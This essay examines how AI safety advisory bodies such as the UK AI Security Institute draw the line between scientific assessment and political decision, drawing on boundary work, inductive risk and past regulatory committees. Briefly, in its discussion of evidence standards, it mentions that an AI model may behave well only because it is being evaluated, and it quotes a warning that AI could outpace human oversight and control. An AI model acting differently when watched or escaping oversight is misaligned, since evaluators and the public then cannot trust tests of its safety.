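# Scientific advice and political decision in AI safety bodies: how the line between them is drawn

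## Boundary work and the bodies that advise on AI safety

Since 2023 governments have set up expert bodies to study the risks of advanced AI. Some test AI models, and others review published research and summarise it for officials. Their staff and members generally say that their job is to assess what AI systems can do and what could go wrong, and that politicians or diplomats decide what to do about it.

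The British AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the UK government, describes itself in typical terms. It studies AI risks and possible solutions "to inform governments so they can keep the public safe". This wording does not rule out recommendations, but it makes clear that governments decide. A reader who accepts it also accepts that the institute's findings are knowledge, which a minister can dispute only with better evidence, and that the institute will not have to answer for what the minister then does.

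On its home page, the same AI Security Institute describes the more ambitious job of working with companies and other governments "to affect how AI is developed and to shape global policymaking". Both descriptions may well be accurate, and the institute's staff can use whichever suits the occasion. Sociologists of science have studied this kind of self-description for four decades and call it boundary work.

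### Boundary work

The term "boundary work" comes from the sociologist Thomas Gieryn. Philosophers had long looked for the property that separates science from everything else; Karl Popper, for instance, proposed that a scientific theory must be refutable by evidence. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, instead looked at how people draw the line in practice, as when school administrators include chemistry in the curriculum but not alchemy, or funding agencies support physicists but not psychics. He defined boundary work as scientists' "attribution of selected characteristics to the institution of science" to mark other activities as non-science. Later scholars extended the idea to the line between science and politics, where boundary work is what people say and do to mark some claims as science and others as politics, and so to settle who has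 authority over them.

Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London and campaigned for public funding for science. One of his rivals was the Church, which had authority over how people understood nature and over much of what schools taught. The others were engineers and craftsmen, who had built the steam engine and the telegraph apparently without much help from scientists, which weakened the case for funding research.

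Tyndall described science differently depending on its rival. He called it empirical and useful when he was arguing against the Church, because scientists check their theories against observed facts and their discoveries improve the material life of the nation. But when he wanted to distinguish scientists from engineers, he described science as theoretical and pure. He argued that a brewer knows from experience which conditions produce good beer, but only a scientist can explain why. He also argued that science needs no practical use to justify it, any more than Homer's *Iliad* does.

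The technique did not always work. From 1866 Tyndall was scientific adviser to the Board of Trade on how to light Britain's lighthouses. He wanted more fundamental research, while the engineers who also advised the Board were content to make decisions using existing knowledge. The Board sided with the engineers, and Tyndall resigned in protest in 1882.

Science really is both empirical and theoretical, both pure and applied. These tensions give scientists several true descriptions to choose from, and their interests guide the choice, so Gieryn did not accuse Tyndall of lying. Gieryn found that boundary work is likely on three occasions: when a profession wants to expand into a rival's territory, to shut out competitors (as Edinburgh anatomists did with phrenologists, who read character from the bumps on a skull), or to protect its independence by placing the blame for bad consequences elsewhere.

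Protection is the motive most relevant to scientific advice, and Gieryn illustrated it with a 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences. Reagan administration officials feared that the Soviet military was benefiting from openly published American research, and they wanted tighter controls. The Academy's panel answered that basic research at universities was distinct from technology, and that the serious leaks came from equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. But when the panel discussed funding, it blurred this distinction by reminding legislators how much basic research contributes to technological progress.

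AISI's two self-descriptions show a similar flexibility, though the resemblance is not evidence of a motive. Advisers also have a good democratic reason to stop short of decisions, which the political scientist Don K. Price stated in a 1965 passage quoted by Jasanoff (2006) in *Transparency in Public Science*. He held that people concerned solely with truth are entitled to govern themselves, and that the closer they come to exercising power, the more they must submit to the judgement of the electorate. On this view, unelected experts who leave the choice to ministers are respecting a limit on their own authority. Gieryn's analysis does not refute Price's, because it explains how people draw such a line and what they gain by it but leaves open whether they should draw one.

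### Regulatory science and boundary organisations

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies at Harvard, gave the knowledge that advisory bodies produce its usual name. The name arose in the United States after a wave of new laws on health, safety and the environment. Jasanoff (2021) recounts in *Back from the Brink* that these laws required companies to supply expensive information about their products and allowed agencies to fill the gaps in what the public knew. The agencies relied on a growing corps of scientific advisers, whom Jasanoff calls a "fifth branch" of government.

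Jasanoff called the knowledge they worked with regulatory science. In a 2011 interview, which Making Science Public's *You say regulatory science, I say mandated science* (2014) draws on, she defined it as "that body of scientific and technical knowledge which serves regulatory decision making". A university researcher usually picks a problem and works on it until the result satisfies other specialists. But a regulatory scientist gets the problem from an agency, often with a deadline, and has to produce something "good enough for decisions", as Jasanoff put it, even where the evidence is incomplete. The question may also span several disciplines. When a US drug committee votes on whether a medicine is safe and effective, each member has to weigh toxicology, clinical results and much else, whatever their own field.

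In the laboratory, the approval of peers is normally enough. But Jasanoff argues that once officials use a finding to justify a public decision, people outside the field start asking to see how the researchers reached it. For example, industries facing an American limit on fine particles in the air demanded the underlying health data, although the study had passed peer review and appeared in a leading medical journal. Such critics want to know whether the science is good, what it is good for, and whether it is good enough for that purpose.

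Much of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) work fits this description. The institute tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, on hacking tasks. Recent ones matched closed models that leading companies had released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months the institute had measured through most of 2025. Academic researchers could have run the same tests, but a gap in months is most useful to an official who wants to know how long defenders have before a dangerous skill becomes available to everybody.

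Regulatory science also differs from lobbying. A lobbyist starts with the decision a client wants and looks for evidence to support it, whereas a regulatory scientist is supposed to report the result whichever side it helps. Jasanoff, in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, describes the field as accountable to "epistemic as well as normative demands", that is, to standards of knowledge and of what is right, and therefore open to attack from both scientists and politicians. Drawing on her case studies of American advisory committees, she also argues that no line between science and policy exists before the advice begins, and that advisers and officials make one as they go along.

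If people can redraw the line whenever it suits them, politicians may distort the science, or experts may present political choices as technical ones. The political scientist David Guston acknowledged in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2001) that this flexibility "may threaten some important values and interests". He looked for a remedy in the boundary organisation, a type of institution that works between science and politics and answers to both.

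Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, set three criteria:

- The organisation helps people to create and use things that have a value on both sides. A patent is an example: the scientist uses it to prove who made a discovery first, and the politician uses it to measure what public research money has produced.
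- People from both science and politics take part, along with professionals who mediate between them.
- The organisation has a distinct line of accountability to each side.

The last criterion distinguishes a boundary organisation from a university laboratory, which answers mainly to other scientists, and from a lobby group, which answers to its clients. Guston drew here on principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) whom it cannot fully watch. A boundary organisation has two principals and lasts only as long as it satisfies both. One of the workshop's cases was the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry fund jointly to study air pollution. Guston also pointed to Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which had a reputation for political neutrality. A new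 Republican majority still abolished the office in 1995, mainly to show that it was serious about cutting spending.

The workshop's participants concluded from five cases that the concept was useful. They called their exercise a "plausibility probe" and did not test whether boundary organisations move knowledge into policy better than other arrangements. The concept fits the AI bodies unevenly. AISI has an obvious political principal in the minister above it, but its tie to the scientific community is looser and runs mostly through publication, recruitment and reputation. AISI also depends on the companies whose models it tests, and Guston's two-sided scheme has no separate place for them.

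### The bodies and their formal powers

Of the five bodies that matter most here, two are national institutes that test models, two review research for an international readership, and one advises the European Union's regulator.

| Body | Founder and date | Legal basis | Main product | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK government, November 2023 | No statute of its own; part of a government department | Model tests, research, advice to ministers | None to make companies share models |
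| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US Department of Commerce, November 2023 | No founding statute; part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Model evaluations, guidelines, work on voluntary standards | Set up without power to compel; works through voluntary agreements with companies |
| International AI Safety Report | UK government, with the countries at the Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Summit statement; no treaty | Reviews of the evidence, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 | None |
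| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) | UN General Assembly, August 2025 | General Assembly resolution | Annual summary report and shorter briefs | None over states or companies |
| Scientific panel under the EU AI Act | EU legislators, 2024; the European Commission set its detailed rules in March 2025 | Article 68 of the AI Act | Advice and warnings to the EU's AI Office | Can issue a "qualified alert" about a model; the Commission decides what follows |

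Both national institutes changed their names in 2025. AISI began as the AI Safety Institute, and its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI, as the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* put it. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI.

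AISI also seems to have moved within government. Its own website still lists the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as its parent, while the government's central page for the AI Security Institute puts it in the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office was also the lead publisher of a press release issued jointly with the institute in October 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

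AISI still lacked legal powers in late 2026. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and count similar organisations in ten other countries. They also warn that it relies on the goodwill of the leading companies for access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, includes "Lack of statutory powers for model access" in a list of ten gaps in British law and policy. The list begins with the need to define harms and acceptable risks, and model tests cannot settle how much risk is acceptable.

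The EU panel is the only body in the table whose opinion has a legal consequence. If its experts suspect that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete risk across the Union, they can send the AI Office a qualified alert, and the Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model. The experts cannot order a company to do anything, but their alert can give the Commission legal grounds to act, so assessment and decision are closer together than in the other four cases.

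Advisers without formal power can still have considerable influence. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham reads out the institute's belief, which it called highly uncertain, that AI could improve more quickly than people's "ability to oversee and control" it, and that the resulting harm could be significant. The two passages he read out describe a danger but recommend nothing. Burnham then put forward four principles: human control at every level, transparency from developers, independent verification of how they manage risks, and the use of AI for good. The principles were the prime minister's, but when he explained where the "intervention" had come from, he named talks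 with AI companies and other leaders and also said, "It has come from the AI Security Institute."

That exchange raises three questions about all these bodies. The first is how values enter technical findings. Calling a possible harm significant, and raising it with a prime minister while still highly uncertain, takes a judgement about what matters as well as evidence about AI systems. The second is how advisers and politicians keep the line between them when a prime minister credits the advisers with a political initiative. The third is who is accountable if the policy turns out too weak or needlessly strict: the politicians who chose it, or the experts whose assessment persuaded them.

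## How value judgements enter technical findings

The AI Security Institute's staff could not have decided from test results alone whether a highly uncertain belief justified a letter to the prime minister, because how much evidence is enough depends partly on what happens if the evidence is misleading. Philosophers of science call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk", and since the 1950s they have argued over whether it brings moral and political values into science itself.

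### The argument from inductive risk

The classic version comes from the American philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Others had already pointed out that values guide the choice of research problems and that scientists have prejudices like everybody else. Rudner thought these points too weak, because a defender of value-free science can reply that neither is part of the scientific method. His own argument is about the method:

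1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their scientific work.

Rudner argued that a factory inspector should be very sure before certifying that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because an error could kill people, but can accept more doubt when passing a batch of belt buckles. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had decided they had to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

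Statisticians make such a choice openly when they set a significance level, the share of tests they will allow to give a false alarm when there is no real effect. The usual level is 5%, or one in twenty. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook that listed three common levels and added, "There is nothing sacred about these three values."

The term "inductive risk" comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel, as Heather Douglas (2000) explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, the paper that revived the debate. Hempel held that values are not evidence for or against a hypothesis, but that a sensible rule for accepting hypotheses requires deciding how bad each kind of error would be. Douglas keeps this distinction. Wanting a chemical to be harmless is no reason to believe that it is, but the harm from wrongly calling it harmless is a good reason to demand more evidence first.

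### When a warning is worth giving

A simple calculation shows how the harm from each kind of error sets the standard of proof. Suppose an adviser must either warn ministers of a danger or stay silent, and believes with probability *p* that the danger is real. Let C(miss) be the harm from staying silent about a real danger, and C(false alarm) the harm from warning about one that isn't real. For simplicity, assume that a correct decision does no harm.

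The expected cost of silence is *p* × C(miss), and the expected cost of a warning is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). The adviser should warn when silence has the higher expected cost:

*p* × C(miss) > (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm)

Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

This is a special case of the Bayes criterion, the rule of choosing the act with the best expected outcome, which Richard Jeffrey (1956) sets out in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Here is how it works for an adviser who puts the probability of danger at 0.15:

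| C(false alarm) | C(miss) | Threshold | Expected cost of warning | Expected cost of silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 1.35 | Warn |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.60 | Stay silent |

Two advisers could agree on all the evidence and on a 0.15 probability that a danger is real, and still give opposite advice without either making a scientific mistake. One thinks missing a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the other thinks it is four times as bad.

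Only the ratio of the harm from a missed danger to the harm from a false alarm matters, so an adviser does not have to put a monetary value on a catastrophe. But the ratio is hard to settle, partly because the harms fall on different people. A false alarm about an AI model may reduce its developer's sales and deprive its users of a useful product, while a missed danger may hurt people who never used the model.

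The rule also gives odd results at the extremes. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.001, and warnings issued at that probability would be wrong 999 times in a thousand. Ministers would soon stop listening. An adviser applying the rule therefore has to count this loss of credibility as part of the harm of a false alarm, which raises the threshold.

### Judgements inside a study

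Rudner wrote about the moment when a scientist accepts a hypothesis. Douglas argues that researchers run the same risk of error earlier, when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret the results.

Her main example is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, which toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave female rats one of three daily doses for two years, with about 50 animals at each dose, and then looked for liver tumours. American regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists re-examined the slides in 1980, at the request of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990, at the request of the paper industry. Each review produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review had a new classification system meant to make the task clearer, but they still disagreed and settled the difficult cases by majority vote.

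A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless will miss some cancers and make the chemical look safer than it is, while one who classes them all as cancers will make it look more dangerous. Researchers often deal with this problem by not telling the pathologist which dose each animal received. That did not fully work here, because the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning, and most of the borderline growths were in those rats.

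The results also needed interpreting. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in tumours. This might mean that small amounts of dioxin are safe, but a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal an increase of one percentage point, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a safe threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

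Douglas's earlier dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), used the dioxin dispute to argue against the official division between risk assessment and risk management, in which experts estimate the size of a risk and officials then decide what to do about it. If the estimate depends on how experts treated the borderline slides, they have already weighed some of the consequences before officials see a number.

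The slides are good evidence that experts had room for judgement, but they do not show that a sponsor or a political view influenced any pathologist. Douglas's argument does not depend on such influence, because it concerns what scientists ought to consider when they can foresee the effects of an error. She accepts that values have no role where the chance of error is negligible or where a mistake would affect nothing outside the laboratory.

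### A hypothetical trial of AI assistance

Similar choices arise in testing AI. Suppose a government institute wants to know whether an AI model helps novices with a dangerous biology task. It recruits 50 novices and randomly assigns them to two groups of 25. The first group may use only the internet, and the second may also use the model. Five people in the first group and nine in the second complete the task.

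The success rates are 20% and 36%, a difference of 16 percentage points. If the model had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 21% of the time (the two-sided p-value). This is well above the usual limit of 5%, so the institute can correctly report "no significant uplift" (uplift is the extra help the model gives).

The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, runs from about −8 to +40 percentage points. The model may therefore hinder novices slightly or triple their success rate from 20% to 60%. The institute could just as correctly report that "uplift cannot be excluded".

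A minister would probably find the first sentence reassuring and the second alarming. The first puts the burden of proof on people who suspect a danger, while the second puts it on people who think the model is safe, and the data cannot settle who should carry it.

The trial also had low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. If the model truly raised the success rate from 20% to 36%, a trial of this size would produce a significant result only about 24% of the time. An institute that read "no significant uplift" as "no uplift" would miss that effect about three times in four.

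The institute could relax the significance level from 5% to 25%. The same result would then count as significant, and the power would rise to about 54%, but one in four trials of a harmless model would raise a false alarm. To reduce both false alarms and missed dangers, the institute needs a better test or more people. For 80% power at the 5% level, it would need about 120 people in each group.

More people cost more money, so the institute also has to decide how much certainty is worth paying for. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) discusses a related choice between a burdensome test and a lighter one that may give evaluators slightly less information. It argues that when the evidence is incomplete, deciding whether the difference matters takes "a normative judgment".

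The warning formula uses the probability that the model has a harmful effect, given everything the adviser knows. The p-value of 0.21 is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the model has no effect, so the adviser cannot use it in the formula directly. To estimate the probability of a harmful effect from the trial, the adviser also has to say how likely such an effect seemed beforehand.

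### Leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey's reply to Rudner is close to how AI safety bodies describe their own role. He denied that scientists should accept or reject hypotheses at all. He thought they should say how probable a hypothesis is and let the people who use that probability apply their own values. In the warning formula, the adviser would provide *p* and the minister the costs.

Jeffrey took the example of a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor inoculating children needs to be very sure that it does not, while a vet inoculating pet monkeys can take a larger risk. If a scientist only accepts or rejects the hypothesis that the vaccine is safe, the verdict cannot suit both, but both can use the same probability that the vaccine is safe. A general scientific finding may have hundreds of uses, and no scientist can weigh the consequences of error in all of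 them.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.15 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.15, which also requires a decision about the evidence. Jeffrey answered that scientists do not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He admitted that Rudner's objection was one of the strongest against his view, and that physics textbooks state laws without attaching probabilities to them. He wrote that these difficulties might refute his own account but would not make Rudner's tenable.

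Philosophers still disagree about this exchange. Rivkah Hatchwell, in *Individual values and inductive risk*, uses newer theories of rational belief to defend Jeffrey's reply. *Inductive risk* (2022) concludes that a perfect scientist who follows the rules of probability would not have to make value judgements of a kind that undermines value-free science, but should make them in some cases.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument, but she revives his conclusion that scientists make value judgements for those who advise governments, because they have to communicate their results in a particular form. For example, an adviser whose estimates range from 10% to 40% may have to choose between "unlikely" and "possible" on an official scale. Whichever word the adviser chooses, some readers will worry too much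 or too little.

Gregor Betz (2013) argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* that advisers can keep value judgements out of their findings by hedging, even without exact probabilities. They can report a range, say that an outcome is consistent with current knowledge, or make a finding conditional on an assumption. Advisers would then give the rat liver results under each reading of the slides and each model of the dose, and the whole interval for the novice trial. Betz's reason is that elected institutions should set a society's goals, and they lose some of that power if experts build their own values into the facts.

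Douglas had considered this proposal in a 2009 book, arguing that a statement of uncertainty may itself be wrong and that someone must decide that it is accurate enough. In a passage that Betz quotes, she wrote that "the judgment that some uncertainty is not important is always a moral judgment". Betz replies that advisers can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the claim that plutonium is toxic, which nobody thinks needs hedging. His model is the guidance for authors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a kind of statement for each.

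Betz is right that an adviser can always find something safe to say, but the safest statements are often the least useful. "It is possible that this model helps novices" is almost certainly true, but it would be true of most models and gives a minister little to act on. A more definite statement would be more useful but also more likely to be wrong. The adviser has to decide how definite to be, and that decision again depends partly on how bad each possible error would be.

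Careful reporting still leaves the largest value judgement, how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, to people whom voters can remove. Experts continue to make smaller judgements, which they may not notice. Betz concedes that scientists may lack the time or resources to find every uncertainty, but thinks value-free advice is still an ideal worth approaching. The climate scientists Torbjørn Gundersen interviewed for *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, all IPCC authors, also treat it as a guiding ideal.

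The right standard may also depend on the audience. Stephen John (2015), in *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication*, argues that the problem is about what scientists owe to the people they address, and that the argument from inductive risk does not apply when they address the public at large. A confidential letter to a minister and a published assessment might then call for different standards, because the minister has one decision to make and the readers of a published report, like Jeffrey's doctor and vet, have many.

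### Questions that science can ask but not answer

Hedging helps when researchers have some evidence to report. In *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) described questions on which they may never have enough evidence. He called a question trans-scientific if it is about facts and can be stated in scientific terms, but scientists cannot answer it with science.

Weinberg's best-known example is the effect of very small doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses suggested that 150 millirems, a little less than the yearly limit at the time, might raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. To check this directly, researchers would need about 8 billion mice at the usual 95% confidence level, and 195 million even at 60%. Engineers faced a similar problem in estimating the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which they put at roughly one in 10 million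 per reactor per year. To test the figure, they would have to run 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and they could not prove that they had thought of every way a reactor might fail.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that what a clean test result establishes depends on the rate of harm, the number of prompts and the standard of evidence. In its example of a 520-prompt test, a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in a hundred has only about a 0.5% chance of a clean result, while a model that does so once in a thousand prompts has about a 59% chance. To rule out a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence, testers would need about 3 million clean responses. These figures assume that the prompts are independent and resemble real use, and attackers have every reason to break those assumptions.

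In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie (2026) of Lancaster University calls AI alignment, the work of keeping AI systems' aims compatible with human values, a problem of evidence of absence. He points out that nobody can ethically test an AI system until it causes a catastrophe, that there are no accident statistics, and that a model may behave well only because it is being evaluated. He concludes that the more severe and irreversible a failure would be, the stronger the evidence for a safety claim should be. This is Rudner's rule about the drug and the belt buckles. The rule is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement that wrongly calling a system safe is worse than wrongly holding it back, and someone who expects great benefits from AI may weigh those errors differently.

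Some trans-scientific questions later become scientific ones. A letter in *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. The difference matters to AI safety bodies because if better tests could answer a question, a government has a reason to fund them and perhaps to delay its decision, whereas waiting will not help if no test could answer it.

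Weinberg thought that scientists should say clearly where science ends, and that the public has a right to join the debate beyond that point. He admitted that scientists are often reluctant to do so. In a bitter dispute over low-level radiation, neither side would say that science could not settle the question. His proposal also leaves scientists to decide where science ends, and Gieryn found that they draw that boundary to their own advantage.

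### Words that describe and evaluate

Values can also enter through the words in a finding. Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it describes and evaluates at the same time. Calling an act cruel, for example, both describes and condemns it. *Thick Concepts in Practice* (2009), a doctoral thesis from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, applies this idea to "risk" and "safety". It argues that the description and evaluation in such a concept have to be understood together, and rejects the traditional view that the evaluation is a separate addition to a factual description.

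*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) adopts a technical definition of risk as involving uncertain consequences for "something that humans value", so an expert using this definition cannot identify a risk without some view of what people value. Calling a model "safe" requires a further value judgement. Since no technology is entirely free of risk, the word usually means that the remaining risk is acceptable.

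Betz acknowledges that his defence does not answer this criticism. An adviser who writes that a model "may be unsafe" has hedged the claim, but calling something "unsafe" still involves a value judgement.

Plainer language solves part of the problem. "Nine of 25 novices completed the task with the model's help" is less evaluative than "the model provides dangerous uplift", and a reader who disagrees about the danger can still accept the count. An institute can also define its terms in advance, for example by calling uplift "serious" if the success rate rises by more than 20 points. Anyone can then check whether a result meets the definition. But someone still has to choose 20 points rather than 10 or 40, and in the novice trial all three figures lie within the confidence interval.

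## What studies of advisory committees have found

Long before anyone tested AI models, American regulators argued about who should choose thresholds of this kind. By 1980, companies and campaigners were disputing federal decisions on saccharin, formaldehyde, asbestos and many other substances. The American Industrial Health Council, a trade group, wanted a central panel of scientists, separate from the agencies that wrote the rules, to estimate the risks. Congress ordered a study of whether this separation would help.

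### The Red Book and its revision

The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academy of Sciences, published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* in 1983. Regulators call it the Red Book. For the report, a committee of 14 reviewed the literature, examined how federal agencies worked and traced the regulation of selected chemicals. The members described their own judgements as "necessarily subjective".

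They set out the division between risk assessment and risk management that Douglas later criticised, and left costs, law and politics to the managers. Assessment has four steps, which the National Academies' *Revision of 1983 Framework To Incorporate Ecological Risk Assessment* restates:

1. Hazard identification: can the substance cause the harm at all?
2. Dose-response assessment: how does the harm grow with the dose?
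3. Exposure assessment: how many people come into contact with the substance, and with how much of it?
4. Risk characterisation: taking the other steps together, how much harm should officials expect, and how uncertain is the estimate?

The committee thought that these steps involved policy. It listed dozens of points where the data are insufficient and the assessor has to choose an assumption, such as whether to count benign tumours along with malignant ones. It wanted agencies to write down their standard assumptions in advance so that nobody could adjust them to suit a particular chemical.

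The Red Book committee also rejected the proposal for a central panel. It found that the basic problem was incomplete data, which moving the assessors to a separate body would not fix. It said agencies should keep assessment and management distinct in their thinking and their documents, but that the same agency could do both. Citing the Red Book in support of a strict separation between scientists and officials therefore overstates what the committee recommended.

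A later committee of the Council revised the scheme in 1996. Under the Red Book's model, scientists finished their analysis and then summarised it for the people who had to decide. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* called this a "basic misconception", because summarising a risk already involves "complex, value-laden judgments". If analysts studying a proposed incinerator count only cancer deaths, but residents are worried about miscarriages, even a flawless, clearly summarised analysis will not answer them. The committee proposed what it called an analytic-deliberative process, in which officials, experts and affected citizens decide together what to study and return to that discussion as results come in.

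The evidence for the proposal was thin. The committee gave examples of such processes, but the National Academies conceded that many had not been carefully evaluated and that there was no clear definition of success. Both reports offer the considered advice of experienced people, but researchers had to follow particular committees to find out what advisers and officials actually do.

### Negotiating the boundary at two American agencies

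Jasanoff's *The Fifth Branch* (1990), the best-known study of this kind, reconstructs disputes at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In an earlier paper on cancer-causing chemicals, she had found that each side used the Red Book's vocabulary, including terms such as "risk assessment" and "peer review", "to allocate the right to interpret science" in its own interest. A company could call a question scientific and demand that scientists settle it, while an agency could call the same question a matter of policy so that it could decide it itself.

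One of her cases at the EPA was the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, seven outside experts who review the science behind national limits on air pollution. For each pollutant, the agency's staff prepared a summary of the research and a "staff paper", which explained what the research implied for a limit and usually offered a range of possible levels. The committee discussed both documents in public and asked for changes. Once satisfied, it sent the head of the agency a "closure" letter confirming that the documents were a sound basis for a decision. The head of the agency then chose the limit.

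The EPA's review of its carbon monoxide limits strained this arrangement. In 1980 the agency proposed limits that relied heavily on experiments by the cardiologist Wilbert Aronow, who reported that heart patients felt chest pain sooner during exercise after breathing small amounts of the gas. The committee had approved the documents that used this work. In 1983 the EPA learned that the FDA had serious doubts about Aronow's drug trials, and a special panel advised the agency not to rely on his carbon monoxide experiments. The committee reviewed the remaining studies and concluded in 1984 that they were still sufficient. It recommended that the agency consider limits about as protective as the existing ones. In 1985 the EPA kept its main limit of nine parts per million, averaged over eight hours.

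The committee had offered a view on how much protection people should have, which is a question of policy. But it named no number and only asked the EPA to "consider" its view, so the decision still visibly belonged to the agency. Jasanoff attributes the committee's effectiveness to the way it bridged science and policy, which a strict reading of its remit would have ruled out.

The EPA had a worse experience with its pesticide panel. In 1985 the panel judged the animal studies on Alar, a chemical that farmers sprayed on apples, too weak to support an estimate of the cancer risk. The agency dropped its plan for a ban and demanded new studies. Early results pointed to a risk, a television programme alarmed parents, and in 1989 the manufacturer stopped selling Alar for use on American food crops. Jasanoff's chapter on the panel is titled "Advisers as Adversaries" because the panel had judged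 the agency's work without helping to shape it.

The FDA tried an even stricter separation. In 1980 it convened a Public Board of Inquiry to rule on the sweetener aspartame. The board consisted of three outside scientists, who heard evidence much as a court does. The FDA asked them whether aspartame could damage the brain, whether it might cause brain tumours in rats, and whether, given the answers, it should be on the market. The board dismissed the concern about brain damage, but it found that the rat studies had not ruled out tumours and advised against approval until there was more research.

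In 1981 the FDA's commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, overruled the board and approved the sweetener. Hayes used different figures for how often untreated rats develop such tumours, and concluded that the evidence met the legal standard of reasonable certainty of no harm. The dispute was partly about the rat data and partly about how much doubt is tolerable in a food additive. The board and the FDA had never agreed on how much doubt to accept, whereas the EPA's staff and its air committee exchanged drafts until they agreed.

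Jasanoff concluded from such cases that committees gain authority by negotiating the boundary with officials. Together, advisers and officials decide which issues to treat as scientific and how far the advisers may go towards a recommendation. Afterwards, both present the outcome as a division between science and policy, which helps it survive attack. Attempts to fix the line in advance and keep advisers strictly behind it were less successful.

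A successful negotiation produces what Jasanoff calls a "serviceable truth", which is knowledge that meets scientific standards, can support a reasoned decision, and assures people at risk that their interests have not been sacrificed to a demand for impossible certainty. She does not mean a convenient falsehood, since the carbon monoxide finding had to hold up without its most important experiments. But an agreement can serve everyone who negotiated it and still fail people who had no part in it. Jasanoff also judges success largely by whether a dispute ended, and disputes can end because opponents run out of money or a new administration loses interest.

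### What the National Academy shows and hides

A 1972 federal law required the EPA's committees to meet in public. The National Academy of Sciences worked mostly in private, and Stephen Hilgartner studied how it still persuades the public to trust its reports. His book *Science on Stage* (2000) treats advice as a form of drama. In *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts*, published in Times Higher Education, he describes advisory bodies as performers who shape what the audience sees and hide other activities "backstage".

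Hilgartner compared three Academy reports on diet and health. *Diet, Nutrition, and Cancer* (1982) advised Americans to eat less fat and more fruit, vegetables and whole grains, and became very influential. *Toward Healthful Diets* (1980) said healthy adults did not need to cut down on cholesterol. It lost much of its credibility after critics pointed out that some members of its committee had worked for the food industry. The Academy's president, Frank Press, refused to publish the third report, a 1985 revision of the recommended daily amounts of vitamins and minerals, after the Academy's reviewers objected to its lower figures for vitamins A and C. By then the dispute had leaked to the press, and campaigners feared that lower figures would justify cuts in food aid for the poor.

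The Red Book, which Press also approved, is a good example of what an Academy report tells readers about its review. In a notice at the front, the National Research Council says that it chose the authors "with regard for appropriate balance" and that a separate group reviewed the text. The notice does not name the reviewers or describe what they changed, so readers cannot tell whether the criticism was mild or nearly stopped the report from being published.

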